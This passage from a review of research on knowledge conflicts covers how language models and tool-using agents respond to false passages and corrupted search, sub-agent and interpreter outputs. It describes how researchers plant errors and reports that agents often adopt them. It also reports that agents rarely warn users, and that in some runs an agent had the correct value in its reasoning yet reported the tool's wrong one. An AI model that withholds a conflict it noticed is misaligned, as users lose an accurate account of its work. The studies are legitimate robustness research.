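Luo and colleagues also used two other sets of passages. FaithEval contains claims that plainly contradict common knowledge, and the models followed these least often. The other set was new, and consisted of encyclopedia-style articles written by a language model, each supporting the most believable wrong answer to a difficult exam question in psychology, economics or health. Models followed these articles more often than the passages in the older sets, especially in psychology. This matches Xie's contrast between clumsy and convincing passages, although the sets also differ in subject and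 difficulty.

Only about a third of the answers pointed out the contradiction. Models that pointed it out were much more likely to keep the correct answer, but pointing it out may not be the cause. Strong prior knowledge of a fact may make both more likely, so instructing models to point out contradictions might not help.

*Memory vs. Context?* (2026) tested the effect of coherent text on 31 models by comparing a single false sentence with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens that developed the same claim. The passage made every model more likely to give the false answer. The median increase in probability was 0.19, but the range was 0.01 to 0.57, so coherent text barely affected some models. The passage was also longer and more detailed, and either difference could account for part of the effect.

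*MemoReason* (2026) replaced real names in documents with invented ones and asked models questions that required reasoning. For models including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.5-27B, accuracy fell as the share of replaced names rose toward half, then partly recovered when all the names were invented. A half-edited document makes false claims about people the model still recognizes, while a fully edited one is unfamiliar but doesn't contradict anything the model knows.

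The effect of model size that Longpre and colleagues found does not hold in every study. Xie and colleagues also found that larger models resisted crude substitutions more, and suggested that these models were better at noticing incoherent text. But Kortukov and colleagues describe a study of GPT-3 models in which the larger ones changed their answers more readily.

Larger models can also give a kind of answer that the memorization ratio does not count. In *Cited but Unused* (2026), some answers included both the passage's value and the model's memorized value, along with a statement that the source seemed wrong. Such answers never came from models below 7 billion parameters and came only once from a model of that size, but they made up a quarter of the records for Qwen2.5-14B. The original scoring rule discarded them as undetermined because they contained both values. A study that scores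 only two outcomes will therefore leave out what may be the most useful response.

It is less clear whether current models still favor their prior answers when the prompt contains passages supporting each side. Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues gave agents two contradictory passages, with questions drawn partly from Xie's dataset. An agent built on GPT-5 scored 3.2%, compared with 58.4% when the passages agreed, and one built on Qwen3.5-27B scored 6.5%, compared with 60.0%. Choosing a passage at random should produce about 50% if one of them is right. The low scores may partly reflect the choice of questions or the strict matching of answers. The contradiction clearly disrupted the task, but the scores don't show which passage the agents preferred, so they neither confirm nor refute Xie's finding.

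### What a passage in the prompt can establish

If two passages differ only by an edit and a model answers "Germany" with one and "Taiwan" with the other, the edit caused the change, at least if the model answers consistently when the same prompt is repeated. Comparisons between different kinds of passage are less precise. Xie's fluent passages differ from the substitutions in coherence, length, detail and the authority they invoke, and the experiment can't separate their effects. ClashEval and other later experiments vary such properties more systematically.

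The edited text is artificial, and real errors can take other forms, such as an outdated page, a misread table or an article about someone with the same name. Kortukov and colleagues used real documents instead, but all of them were correct.

The instructions given to models also make these results harder to interpret. Xie and colleagues told models to answer from the evidence, and Kortukov and colleagues told them to extract the answer directly from the document. A model that then names Néma as the capital of France may be following the instruction, regardless of what it would otherwise answer. Sun, Bai and Dredze found that the outcome depends on whether the task calls for the passage's content or the model's own knowledge.

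Finally, the model in these experiments did not look for the passage itself, whereas an agent chooses a tool, writes the query and can search again if the result looks wrong. Any of these steps could make the agent more or less likely to accept what it finds. One example may be the gap that Yang and colleagues found between program outputs from a tool call and the same outputs in a user message.

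## Experiments that vary confidence, plausibility and phrasing

Several experiments vary one property of the evidence at a time, such as the size of an error or the source of a claim, and measure how much the model's answer changes.

### How far the false value is from the truth

Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, altered facts in documents by graded amounts. Their 1,294 questions cover drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and locations, and each comes with a document that contains the answer. For doses, records and news figures, they multiplied the correct number by ten factors between 0.1 and 10. They shifted years by up to about a century in either direction. For names and cities, they had a language model write replacements of three kinds:

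| Correct | Slight | Significant | Comical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob Green | Rob Greene | Bilgorn Grevalle | Blob Lawnface |
| Miami | Fort Lauderdale | Marisole | Miameme |

One question is about the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic drug, for agitation. The reference answer is 30 mg, and GPT-4o answered 20 mg without a document. It switched to 30 or 45 mg when the document gave those values, but it kept 20 mg when the document gave 3, 12 or 300 mg. GPT-4o thus ignored the absurd doses but accepted 45 mg, a false dose fairly close to the correct one.

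Across the dataset, models followed the document less often the further its value was from the reference answer. Claude Opus followed false values 30% less often than GPT-4o when the values were altered to the same degree.

The reference answers are not always correct. One published example gives the Olympic record for 10,000 meters of speed skating as 49.45 seconds, which would require a speed of over 700 km/h. When the researchers multiplied this time by ten, GPT-4o accepted the result of about eight minutes. The benchmark counts that as accepting an extreme error, even though the altered time is closer than the reference answer to the twelve-plus minutes that skaters actually take.

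To measure both kinds of error, Wu and colleagues looked at cases where only the prior answer or only the document was correct.

| Model | Wrong acceptance (document false) | Wrong rejection (document correct) | Accuracy over both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 4.2% | 74.3% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 5.1% | 65.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 7.4% | 62.4% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 4.1% | 61.5% |
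| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 5.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama-3 | 52.9% | 4.1% | 50.0% |

The accuracy column gives the two kinds of case equal weight, so a model that always followed the document would score 50%. The paper also reports wrong acceptance for GPT-4o as 30.4%, apparently because that figure is a share of all cases instead of only those with a false document. These models date from 2024, but a later experiment, described below, found that GPT-5.2 also accepts plausible errors far more often than implausible ones.

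### Confidence in the prior answer

Wu and colleagues also compared how often a model followed the document with the model's confidence, measured as the average probability it gave to the tokens of its answer when it had no document. They sorted the answers into ten confidence bands and fitted a line for each model and subject. The slopes ranged from −0.1 to −0.45. At a slope of −0.45, the model follows the document 4.5 percentage points less often for each 10-point increase in its answer's probability. The rate fell more steeply with confidence for questions about dates than for questions about news.

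Models therefore rely on documents more when they are less sure, as Bayes' rule requires. But the researchers varied only the documents, not the models' confidence, so some other property of the questions could explain part of the slope. For example, the models may have been most confident about well-known subjects, for which a false value could also be easier to recognize.

Token probability is also an unreliable guide to accuracy. On questions about names, GPT-4o gave its answers an average probability of 0.85 but got only 44.5% right. On sports records, the average was 0.50, and it got 62.8% right. If GPT-4o relied on these probabilities when it saw conflicting information, it would keep wrong names and discard correct records too often.

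Even so, the probabilities are useful for choosing between two answers. Wu and colleagues had the model answer once without the document and once with it, then kept whichever answer had the higher average token probability. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 69.3%.

Comparing raw probabilities favors the document, because models give high probabilities to most answers they produce with a document in the prompt. The researchers therefore compared percentiles. Suppose the model's prior answer has a probability of 0.85 and its answer with the document has a probability of 0.95. The raw comparison selects the answer with the document. But if 0.85 is higher than the probabilities of 80% of the model's prior answers, and 0.95 is higher than those of only 40% of its answers with documents, the percentile comparison keeps the prior answer.

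With percentiles, GPT-4o's accuracy rose to 75.4%. It accepted about 21% of false documents, down from about 61%, but rejected about 17% of correct ones, up from about 4%. Llama-3's rejections of correct documents rose to about 38%.

This trade is worthwhile only if the documents are wrong often enough. If we count only these two errors, GPT-4o makes fewer mistakes with the percentile method only when more than about a quarter of its conflicts come from false documents. That share is half in the benchmark, but it could easily fall below a quarter for a search engine restricted to a well-kept medical reference, and the method would then cause more errors than it prevents.

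*Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) makes this point in general terms and proposes that users set an estimate of how often documents are right in their system. It also tested AdaCAD, a method that adjusts how strongly the context affects the output. On questions the model could answer correctly on its own, it gave a wrong answer for 70% of the wrong contexts with AdaCAD and 20% without it.

### Persuasion and susceptibility scores

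A count of changed answers leaves out smaller effects. If a false passage lowers the probability of the correct answer from 0.95 to 0.60, the model still gives that answer, although the passage has had a considerable effect. In *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, Du and colleagues defined two scores that include such changes. For a question *x* about a particular person or place, a passage *c* and possible answers *a*, they are

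persuasion(c, x) = Σₐ p(a | c, x) × ln [p(a | c, x) / p(a | x)]

susceptibility(x) = Σ꜀ p(c) × persuasion(c, x)

Here p(a | c, x) is the probability of an answer after the model has read the passage, and p(a | x) is the average of that probability over all the passages. The persuasion score is zero if a passage leaves the answer probabilities at their average and grows as the passage moves them further from it. Susceptibility is the average persuasion score over all the passages, so it measures how easily text in general can change the answer to that question.

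Suppose there are two possible answers and two equally likely passages, one for each answer. The table compares a question about an invented country with one about a familiar country.

| | Invented country | Familiar country |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of answer 1 after the passage for answer 1 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Probability of answer 1 after the passage for answer 2 | 0.10 | 0.82 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.90 |
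| Persuasion scores of the two passages | 0.37 and 0.37 | 0.05 and 0.03 |
| Susceptibility | 0.37 | 0.04 |

The largest possible susceptibility with two answers is ln 2, or about 0.69. A model would reach it by becoming completely certain of whichever answer the passage gave.

Du and colleagues calculated the scores for six sizes of Pythia, a family of open research models, on 122 kinds of facts about equal numbers of real and invented subjects. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, real subjects were significantly less susceptible than invented ones for 73 of the 122 kinds of facts with open-ended questions, and for 61 with yes/no questions. The difference generally grew with model size. Facts that appeared more often in the training data were also less susceptible, but the correlation was weak (−0.23).

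The scores have two weaknesses. They depend only on the first token of the answer, so two answers that begin with the same token count as identical. The persuasion score also ignores direction, so a passage that strengthens a correct answer counts as persuasive too. *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du and colleagues, 2025) addresses the second weakness with a score for how far a passage moves the model's answers toward a chosen target.

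### Relevance and signs of credibility

People often judge a text by its references, tone and apparent expertise. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, tested whether such features also affect language models. They collected disputed questions, such as whether the sweetener aspartame is linked to cancer, and searched the web for passages arguing for each side. They then gave a model one passage from each side and asked it to answer yes or no. They tested every pair in both orders, because models sometimes favor a passage because of its position. A passage's win rate is the share of its pairings in which the model's answer agrees with it.

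In most of the five models, including Llama 2 and an early version of Claude, passages had a higher win rate when their content was closer to the question. GPT-4 was the exception. Readability and variety of vocabulary did not correlate with the win rate.

The researchers then edited the passages. As a control, they added "Thanks for reading!" to the end. Compared with this control, adding scientific references or more information, or rewriting the passage in a more objective tone, either made no difference to the win rate or lowered it. Adding a first line stating that the text was about the question raised the win rate substantially.

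A model can reasonably prefer relevant text, since that text is more likely to contain the answer. But a line that repeats the question adds no evidence, so it shouldn't change the answer. Website owners can also easily influence models by adding such a line.

Wan and colleagues told the models to use only the text provided, so their experiment measures which of two competing passages a model follows, not what makes it give up its prior answer. On that second question, Du and colleagues also found a large effect of relevance. For at least 95% of the kinds of facts they tested with open-ended questions, passages that mentioned the question's subject had higher persuasion scores than passages that didn't.

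### Named sources

In a newer experiment, the source of a claim did matter. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models two tables that described the same fictional person, organization or product but differed in one value, such as a date of birth. They attributed each table to an invented source, such as a civil registry, a local newspaper, a named individual or a social media account. Because the subjects were fictional, the models had no prior answer.

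They measure how much the probability of an answer changes when they add the sources. If a model gives one birth date a probability of 0.5 without sources, and 0.7 when that date comes from a registry and the rival date from a social media account, the score is 0.2.

Overall, the models favored government sources, then newspapers, then individuals and social media accounts. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both government sources and newspapers to either individuals or social media accounts. They also favored newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers, while a person's age, gender or academic title had little effect.

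These results are compatible with those of Wan and colleagues, who removed web addresses and changed the style of the text. A scholarly tone is easy to imitate, but if a source label is true, it is sensible to prefer a registry's birth date to a stranger's, because the registry has better access to that information. Schuster and colleagues also made the two claims equally plausible, so even a mild preference for a source could show.

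A developer can't reliably learn which sources a model trusts by asking it. When Schuster and colleagues asked, the stated preference was in the same direction as the model's behavior but stronger in 139 of 195 comparisons, and in 38 it was opposite to the behavior. Wan and colleagues found that models' ratings of how convincing a passage was had little to do with its win rate.

### Assertive wording, negation and instructions

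Starting a claim with "Definitely" made it more persuasive to the Pythia models, but mainly for yes/no questions. Du and colleagues suggest that the word may simply make "yes" a more likely next token. The effect was strongest in the medium-sized models.

*Memory vs. Context?* tested the effect of negation by comparing sentences that gave a false capital with sentences stating that the same city was *not* the capital. In the 160-million-parameter version of Pythia, the negation made little difference to how often the model answered with that city. In the 12-billion-parameter version, it lowered the rate by 42 percentage points. The smaller model seems to respond more to the mention of a city than to the claim about it.

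The user's instructions also affect the outcome. In *ClashEval*, Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4 a strict prompt, which told it to use only the document, and a loose one, which told it to use its own judgment as well. With the loose prompt, GPT-4 followed the document less often, and the rate fell more steeply as its confidence in its prior answer rose. The slopes in the paper therefore depend partly on the prompt.

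### Repetition and order

Repeating a claim should not make it more believable unless the repetitions come from separate sources. Yet when *Memory vs. Context?* added a second copy of a false sentence, every size of Pythia gave the false answer in 85–97% of cases. More copies made little difference because the rate was already high. Schuster and colleagues found that repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse the models' preference for the more credible one. Further training reduced this effect by up to 79.2%.

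Some models partly discount repeated text. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) started with one document on each side of a claim and then added more to one side. Repetition changed the answer less in this setup than when only the model's prior answer opposed the repeated text. Paraphrases of one document also lost their effect faster than distinct documents did, as they should, since a paraphrase contains no new evidence.

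Adding related documents that don't repeat the false value, by contrast, makes models less likely to accept it. When Wu and colleagues placed four such documents alongside the altered one, GPT-4o's rate of wrong acceptance fell from 58.2% to 38.3%, and it followed correct documents only slightly less often (86.8% instead of 90.3%). Claude Opus's rate of wrong acceptance fell less, from 28.7% to 23.7%, while the rate at which it followed correct documents fell more, from 90.1% to 77.8%.

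The order of passages can also change an answer, as it did for Llama2-7B in experiments by Xie and colleagues. Schuster and colleagues showed models every pair of tables in both orders and found that models with a stronger preference for a position tended to have weaker preferences among sources. Order can hide the effect of a source label because the label makes less difference to a model that favors whichever table comes first.

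### What the task asks for

All of these factors may matter more or less depending on what the model has to do. In *Task Matters*, Sun and colleagues kept the conflicts the same and changed the task. They tested five open models and GPT-5.2 on five tasks:

- copying a sentence from the passage
- answering from the passage alone
- answering from memory alone and ignoring the passage
- combining the passage with memory and giving both answers
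- reading two contradictory passages and giving both answers

The researchers used both plausible and implausible contradictions. In one example, the model's prior answer is that a boulder thrown up by an asteroid impact made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. A passage that attributes the grooves to the gravity of Mars is a plausible contradiction, and one that attributes them to a dance party is implausible. The researchers also wrote versions of the plausible passages with an explanation of why the new answer was right. The table shows the accuracy of two models, in percent.

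| Model and task | Passage agrees | Plausible contradiction | Plausible, with explanation | Implausible contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, passage alone | 87.4 | 70.2 | 85.5 | 41.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, memory alone | 76.7 | 25.7 | 4.1 | 48.4 |
| Mistral-7B, passage alone | 65.3 | 28.5 | 42.2 | 38.2 |
| Mistral-7B, memory alone | 62.6 | 18.4 | 6.4 | 51.4 |

Contradictions did little harm when the model only had to copy a sentence, but they lowered accuracy in the other tasks. Explanations made both models follow the passage more, which helped when they were supposed to answer from the passage but greatly lowered accuracy when they were supposed to answer from memory. Repeating the plausible passage until it was as long as the explained version also improved answers based on the passage alone, and it interfered less with answers from memory than the explanations did.

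When asked to combine both sources, even the best open model gave exactly the two expected answers only 2.1% of the time if the contradiction was plausible. With implausible contradictions, the open models did so 6–14% of the time.

Sun and colleagues conclude, in the version published in the 2026 *Findings of the ACL*, that the damage depends on a task's need for knowledge "rather than conflict plausibility alone". Plausibility still had a large effect in their results. In the memory-only task, GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% when the passage agreed with it, 33.7% with a plausible contradiction and 71.8% with an implausible one. Like the models in *ClashEval*, it was much better at resisting the implausible claims.

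*Task Matters* limits *ClashEval*'s finding about plausibility without contradicting it. *ClashEval* used a single task, in which the model had a document but could also draw on its own knowledge. *Task Matters* found that plausibility matters little for copying, and that its effect varies between models when they must answer from the passage alone. In that case, Qwen2.5-14B followed implausible passages less often than plausible ones, while Mistral-7B followed them more often.

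The comparison between plausible and implausible passages doesn't fully isolate plausibility, because the plausible ones came from existing datasets, while GPT-4o wrote the implausible ones under an instruction to remove any explanations. The results for the passage-only task also seem less reliable than those for the memory-only task. In a side experiment that varied how forcefully the instructions were worded, Mistral-7B scored higher with plausible contradictions (57.5%) than with agreeing passages (44.8%), the reverse of the main result. The memory-only results kept the same pattern at every level of force.

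Developers often use one language model to grade another's answers, and the grader's prior knowledge can also conflict with what it is asked to grade. Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o grade answers against a reference and told it not to check the facts. For a question about whether someone can treat a toothache at home, both the reference and the graded answer said yes, but the graded answer repeated advice from a false passage about sandpaper and motor oil. GPT-4o marked it wrong because the advice was dangerous. On 50 examples, its agreement with human graders was 0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.90 between the humans. The results of a study that uses such a grader to measure wrong acceptance could therefore reflect the grader's prior knowledge as well as the tested model's behavior.

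## Experiments that corrupt what an agent's tools return

Researchers let agents choose their own tools and queries but alter the results before the harness passes them on, to test whether false information misleads these agents too. Yang and colleagues did this with 14 models and three tools: a web search, a second language model that summarizes documents, and a Python interpreter.

### How the researchers altered the results

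For web search, they used 418 questions from FreshQA, a set of factual questions labeled by how quickly the answers change. The agent wrote its own queries, and a search service returned up to five results for each. Another language model then rewrote the results to support a false answer and removed the correct one. For a question about who is chancellor of Germany, there were three false answers, each used in a separate run:

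- plausible: Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor
- unrelated: "11", the correct answer to a different question
- invented: "Teslan Fengrave", a person who doesn't exist

The second tool was a sub-agent, a language model to which the main agent hands part of its work. A user asked for summaries of three documents, and the agent could request each one from the sub-agent. Yang and colleagues had prepared the summaries in advance and replaced one main claim in each. For example, in the summary of *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, they changed the basis of the network design from attention to convolution. In another version of each summary, they kept all the true claims and added a false one.

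The agents used the code interpreter to solve 300 arithmetic problems. Their programs ran normally, but the harness changed every number *o* in the output to

o′ = s × o × r  or  o′ = s × o / r,  where r = 1 + p/100

Here *p* sets the size of the error. It ranged from 1 to 100 for small errors and from 101 to 10,000 for large ones. The sign *s* is either 1 or −1, so half of the results have the wrong sign. In one problem, the agent must find the logarithm of 637.1 to base 2.5, which is 7.047. If *p* is 20, *s* is 1 and the harness multiplies by *r*, the agent sees 8.456. If *s* is −1, it sees −8.456, which is impossible because the logarithm is positive when the number and the base are both greater than 1.

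Calling the tool again didn't help much, because new searches also returned rewritten results and the harness applied the same factor to every program's output within a given problem. An agent could still have found the fault by printing a number it already knew. A program that should print 10, for instance, would print 12 with the factor in the example.

### How often agents adopted the false results

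The table shows averages over the 14 models for plausible search answers, replaced claims in summaries, and small numerical errors. The ranges run from the most resistant model to the least.

| | Web search | Sub-agent | Code interpreter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without the tool | 54.7% | 28.8% | 85.3% |
| Adoption rate | 68.0% | 40.1% | 35.5% |
| Range across models | 41.1–83.4% | 22.5–61.4% | 4.9–60.4% |
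| Override rate | 56.4% | 26.8% | 33.5% |
| Range across models | 21.3–76.4% | 14.1–49.0% | 4.7–60.2% |

The override rate is the better measure here, especially for search. Many of the plausible answers had once been correct, so a model with outdated knowledge might name Scholz without relying on the search results. The override rate mostly excludes such cases.

A model that rejects most false outputs from one tool may still accept them from another. Muse-Glimmer-30B adopted 4.9% of the false interpreter outputs but 67.7% of the false search answers. GPT-5.4-mini adopted 48.8% of the false interpreter outputs, although it solved 93.1% of the problems by itself.

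Yang and colleagues also ran a smaller search test on four models they call frontier models: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6. Adoption rates ranged from 48.9% to 59.3%, and override rates from 33.3% to 40.0%. These figures are imprecise because the test had only 90 questions, with one run per condition. For Sonnet 5, the 95% interval for the override rate runs from 13.6% to 54.5%. The test shows that these models are also vulnerable, but the estimates are too imprecise to rank them.

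A high override rate doesn't prove that the agents reasoned badly. An agent has good reason to doubt its memory when several search results name the same chancellor, and Python's arithmetic is far more reliable than a model's. Accepting a tool's result is hardest to defend when the result is impossible, such as "11" in place of a person's name.

### Which false results agents adopted

Agents adopted 68.0% of the plausible search answers, 36.9% of the invented ones and 12.6% of the unrelated ones, even though the unrelated answers often didn't fit the question at all. Agents may have adopted invented answers more often than unrelated ones because an invented name is at least the right kind of answer to a question about a person.

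With the interpreter, agents adopted 35.5% of results with small errors and 24.5% of those with large ones. The sign had a stronger effect. Among results with small errors, agents adopted 56.3% of those with the correct sign and 14.7% of those with the wrong sign. The 35.5% rate for small errors therefore depends on the researchers' decision to reverse the sign in half of the problems, and would have been above 50% if they had never reversed it.

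For the sub-agent, the adoption rate was 40.1% when a false claim replaced a true one and 27.3% when the researchers added a false claim. The difference may not be due to plausibility, because an agent that shortens a summary may leave out an added claim without judging it false.

The next table divides the results by type of question, again for plausible answers, replaced claims and small errors.

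| Tool | Type of question | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | Answer never changes | 59.7% | 53.9% |
| | Answer changes slowly | 66.1% | 53.6% |
| | Answer changes quickly | 76.6% | 56.1% |
| Sub-agent | Papers from before the models' training cutoffs | 24.0% | 18.8% |
| | Nineteenth-century novels | 40.8% | 39.3% |
| | Papers from after the cutoffs | 55.4% | 49.4% |
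| Code interpreter | Addition | 13.0% | 13.0% |
| | Remainder after division | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| | Division | 36.6% | 36.4% |
| | Multiplication | 42.7% | 42.1% |
| | Exponentiation | 48.0% | 43.8% |
| | Logarithm | 57.1% | 57.7% |

Agents adopted false search answers more often for facts that change quickly, but the override rates were nearly the same for all three groups. The difference in adoption therefore seems to come mainly from questions the models couldn't answer anyway. The similar override rates also mean that agents were hardly more skeptical of false answers about facts that can't go out of date. All 14 models knew that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several changed their answer to Albert II after reading the altered search results.

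In the arithmetic problems, the override rate was lowest for addition and remainders and highest for logarithms. A wrong sum is easy to spot by estimating, whereas a wrong logarithm can look reasonable. This can't explain all of the results, because GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, adopted every false logarithm, including those with the wrong sign.

Reasoning before answering helped in most cases. With reasoning turned on, Qwen3-235B's adoption rate fell from 75.7% to 57.7% for search and from 37.9% to 19.2% for the interpreter. Its override rate for the sub-agent didn't improve (21.4% without reasoning, 22.7% with it).

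### Longer tasks and combinations of tools

Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment with tasks closer to ordinary use. On questions that require several facts from the web, three models averaged an override rate of 47.3%. On mathematical word problems with large numbers, seven models averaged 21.4%, although the harness never reversed the sign in these problems.

The highest override rate, 91.9%, came from multiple-choice questions about long documents that the sub-agent had read and the main agent had not. This figure probably overstates how much knowledge the models gave up. By themselves, they answered only 40.3% of these four-option questions correctly. A model guessing at random would get about 16% of them right in at least two of three runs, so some of the "known" answers were lucky guesses. A model that is only guessing should give up its answer when a report based on the full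 text contradicts it.

Errors from two tools can also combine. In one set of 54 tasks, six models had to look up a literary fact, find the matching value in a table and use it in a calculation. Average accuracy was over 98% when both tools returned correct results. When both returned errors, it fell to 26.2% with the sub-agent and interpreter and 19.8% with web search and the interpreter.

### The same number from a tool and from a user

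In the comparison of tool calls and user messages mentioned earlier, Yang and colleagues also tested a third arrangement, in which the false content appeared under the heading "Context:" in the prompt. These are the average adoption rates for the six models:

| False content | From a tool | From the user | Under "Context:" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search results | 75.4% | 77.4% | 82.7% |
| Summaries | 39.0% | 36.7% | 37.4% |
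| Program outputs | 40.2% | 1.8% | 3.8% |

GPT-5.4-mini adopted 48.8% of the false numbers from the interpreter and none of those from the user. On problems that the six models could solve by themselves, the average override rate fell from 39.4% to 0.2%.

The conditions differed in more than the source of the number. A model with the interpreter had a tool available, wrote the program itself and received the result in a later step. Its instructions also told it to use the tool to solve the problem, so it might have reported a result it would otherwise have rejected. Models may also have recalculated users' numbers and trusted the interpreter's because people make more arithmetic errors than Python does, which would be reasonable. A cleaner test would give the model the same tools and instructions every time and change only where the number appears.

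Whatever the cause, a model that resists false numbers in a prompt may not resist them from an interpreter. For search results, experiments with passages in the prompt seem to be a better guide, at least on average, though individual models differed. Gemma-4-31B adopted 66.0% of the false answers from its own searches and 83.7% of those from the user, while GPT-OSS-20B adopted 81.4% and 74.5%, respectively.

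### Missing warnings

An agent that isn't sure which answer is right can still tell the user about the conflict. Yang and colleagues checked the search and interpreter runs where the agent had adopted a false result, and found such a warning in only 4.2% of the final answers. Most of the warnings came from Muse-Glimmer-30B, which warned the user in 53.3% of the search runs where it had adopted a false result. The rate for the other models was 1.5%. GPT-5.4-nano adopted a false result in 2,462 runs and never gave a warning.

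Some agents adopted a tool's error even though they had written the correct answer in their reasoning. The researchers could read the full reasoning of two Qwen3 models. The 30B model adopted a small error in 355 interpreter runs, and its final reasoning included the correct value in 73.0% of them. The 235B model adopted one in 173 runs, and its final reasoning included the correct value in 64.2%. The 30B model gave no warnings in these runs, and the 235B model gave warnings in 12.

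These runs are stronger evidence of a failure than the adoption rates. It can be reasonable to trust an interpreter, but a user who receives only the interpreter's number can't know that the model also calculated a different one. The instructions asked for a short final answer on the last line, which may have made warnings less likely, but the agent could write anything before that line.

### When a misleading tool is worse than none

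A false result can reduce the benefit of a tool or leave the agent worse off than if it had received no information. To distinguish these outcomes, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blindly Trust It*, kept the agent's instructions and available actions the same and varied only whether the tool returned accurate information, misleading information or none. The scores below are percentages of correct answers, except on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several pages. HotpotQA scores measure how closely the words of an answer match those of the correct one.

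| Task and model | Accurate | None | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| Checking factual claims, Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 |
| School mathematics with a calculator, Qwen2.5-7B | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 |

In every case, the agent did worse with misleading information than with none. Zhang and colleagues call this an inversion of the tool's value.

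In this experiment, unlike that of Yang and colleagues, an agent that asked for a page received a paragraph from another page. The paragraph was usually about something else, so it didn't necessarily contradict what the model knew. Much of the drop in performance may therefore come from agents that never settled on an answer. GPT-4o used an average of 7.81 of its 8 permitted steps, which suggests that it kept searching instead of answering from memory. The 11.0% score on factual claims is also lower than random guessing should produce, since there are only a few possible verdicts.

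The calculator test is closer to a true conflict. The calculator returned whole numbers that were off by about 10%, and it gave the same wrong result if the agent repeated a calculation. Accuracy fell to 14%, below the 52% that the agent reached without any results. This was a pilot with 100 problems and one small model.

In this experiment, a single misleading search did much less damage than repeated ones, because later accurate information undid most of the harm. When only the first search was misleading, Qwen2.5-7B scored 39.1 on HotpotQA, compared with 22.3 when it had no information. When every search returned pages on related subjects that didn't contain the answer, it scored 9.5.

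The scores also give a rough idea of how unreliable a tool can be before an agent should do without it. Let *C*, *N* and *M* be the scores with accurate, no and misleading information, and let *s* be the share of tasks in which the tool misleads the agent throughout. Using the tool is better on average when (1 − s)C + sM is greater than N, which means

s < (C − N) / (C − M)

On HotpotQA, the limit is about 56% for Qwen2.5-7B and 21% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's limit is lower because it can answer more questions from memory, so it gains less from a good tool and loses more from a bad one. Both models are old, and newer ones may have quite different limits.

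### From planted errors to errors in ordinary use

Planted errors can show that a false result caused a wrong answer, but an adoption rate only describes what happens after a tool has returned something false. The share of all answers that are wrong for this reason is

P(false return) × P(agent adopts it, given a false return)

If an agent adopts 68% of false search results and 1% of its searches return a false answer, about 0.7% of its answers will be wrong as a result. If 20% of its searches return a false answer, 13.6% will be wrong. The experiments measure only the adoption rate, not how often searches return false answers.

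The second factor may also differ in ordinary use. Yang and colleagues removed the correct answer from the search results, whereas on the real web a false page often appears next to an accurate one. Real errors may also be concentrated on obscure subjects, where the model has too little prior knowledge to reject them. The first difference would make the experimental rates too high and the second would make them too low, so it isn't clear which way to correct them.

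### Conflicts without planted errors

Cheng and colleagues avoided planting errors. When a model's answers from memory and from tools differed, they asked the model to resolve the conflict. They define two measures:

- Tool bias is the rate of wrong acceptance on questions where only the remembered answer was correct.
- Memory bias is the rate of wrong rejection on questions where only the tool-based answer was correct.

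| Model | Questions with a conflict | Tool bias | Memory bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.1% | 41.7% | 41.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.3% | 39.2% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5% | 44.3% | 40.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 26.9% | 35.8% | 37.3% |
| QwQ 32B | 75.4% | 0.1% | 24.5% |
| Groq-Llama-3 8B | 83.2% | 0.2% | 16.4% |
| Watt 8B | 48.6% | 0.0% | 51.4% |

The paper gives an average conflict rate of 49.8%, but the seven rates in its table average 39.9%. The four largest models had the fewest conflicts. This could be an effect of size, but the models also differ in training and in how well they use tools.

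A model that chose between the two answers at random would score 50% on both measures, so the first four models did only slightly better than chance. Equal biases can still produce different numbers of errors. For GPT-4o, only the tool-based answer was correct on 7.2% of all questions, and only the remembered answer was correct on 2.7%. Multiplying these rates by the two biases shows that, in this test, GPT-4o wrongly rejected the tool-based answer on about 3.0% of questions and wrongly accepted it on about 1.1%.

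The figures for the last three models are harder to believe. Cheng and colleagues interpret their near-zero tool biases to mean that they rely entirely on memory. But a model that always kept its remembered answer would have a memory bias of 100%, and the highest value is 51.4%. Taken literally, QwQ's scores would mean that it is excellent at choosing the right source. The definitions and the interpretation can't both be right, so these three rows are weak evidence of whether the models favor memory or tool outputs.

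### Deference to a tool that makes its own predictions

Some tools are trained models, which make mistakes even when they are working normally. In *When the Tool Decides*, Wang and Vemuri (2026) studied an agent that had to sort research papers into 40 subject categories. Its tool was a graph neural network, which makes predictions about items from the links between them, in this case citations among about 169,000 papers.

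The agent, built on Qwen2.5-7B, gave the same answer as the tool for 97.6–99.2% of the papers. Its answers with the tool matched its answers without it only 17–37% of the time, so the agent would not have agreed with the tool this often on its own. The table groups the papers by how many of their linked papers belong to the same category, since the tool does better when most of them do.

| Linked papers in the same category | Tool alone | Agent with the tool | Agent without tools | Agent that looks up the categories of linked papers |
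|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30% | 30% | 29% | 16% | 13% |
| 30–70% | 44% | 44% | 20% | 40% |
| 70% or more | 71% | 71% | 42% | 81% |

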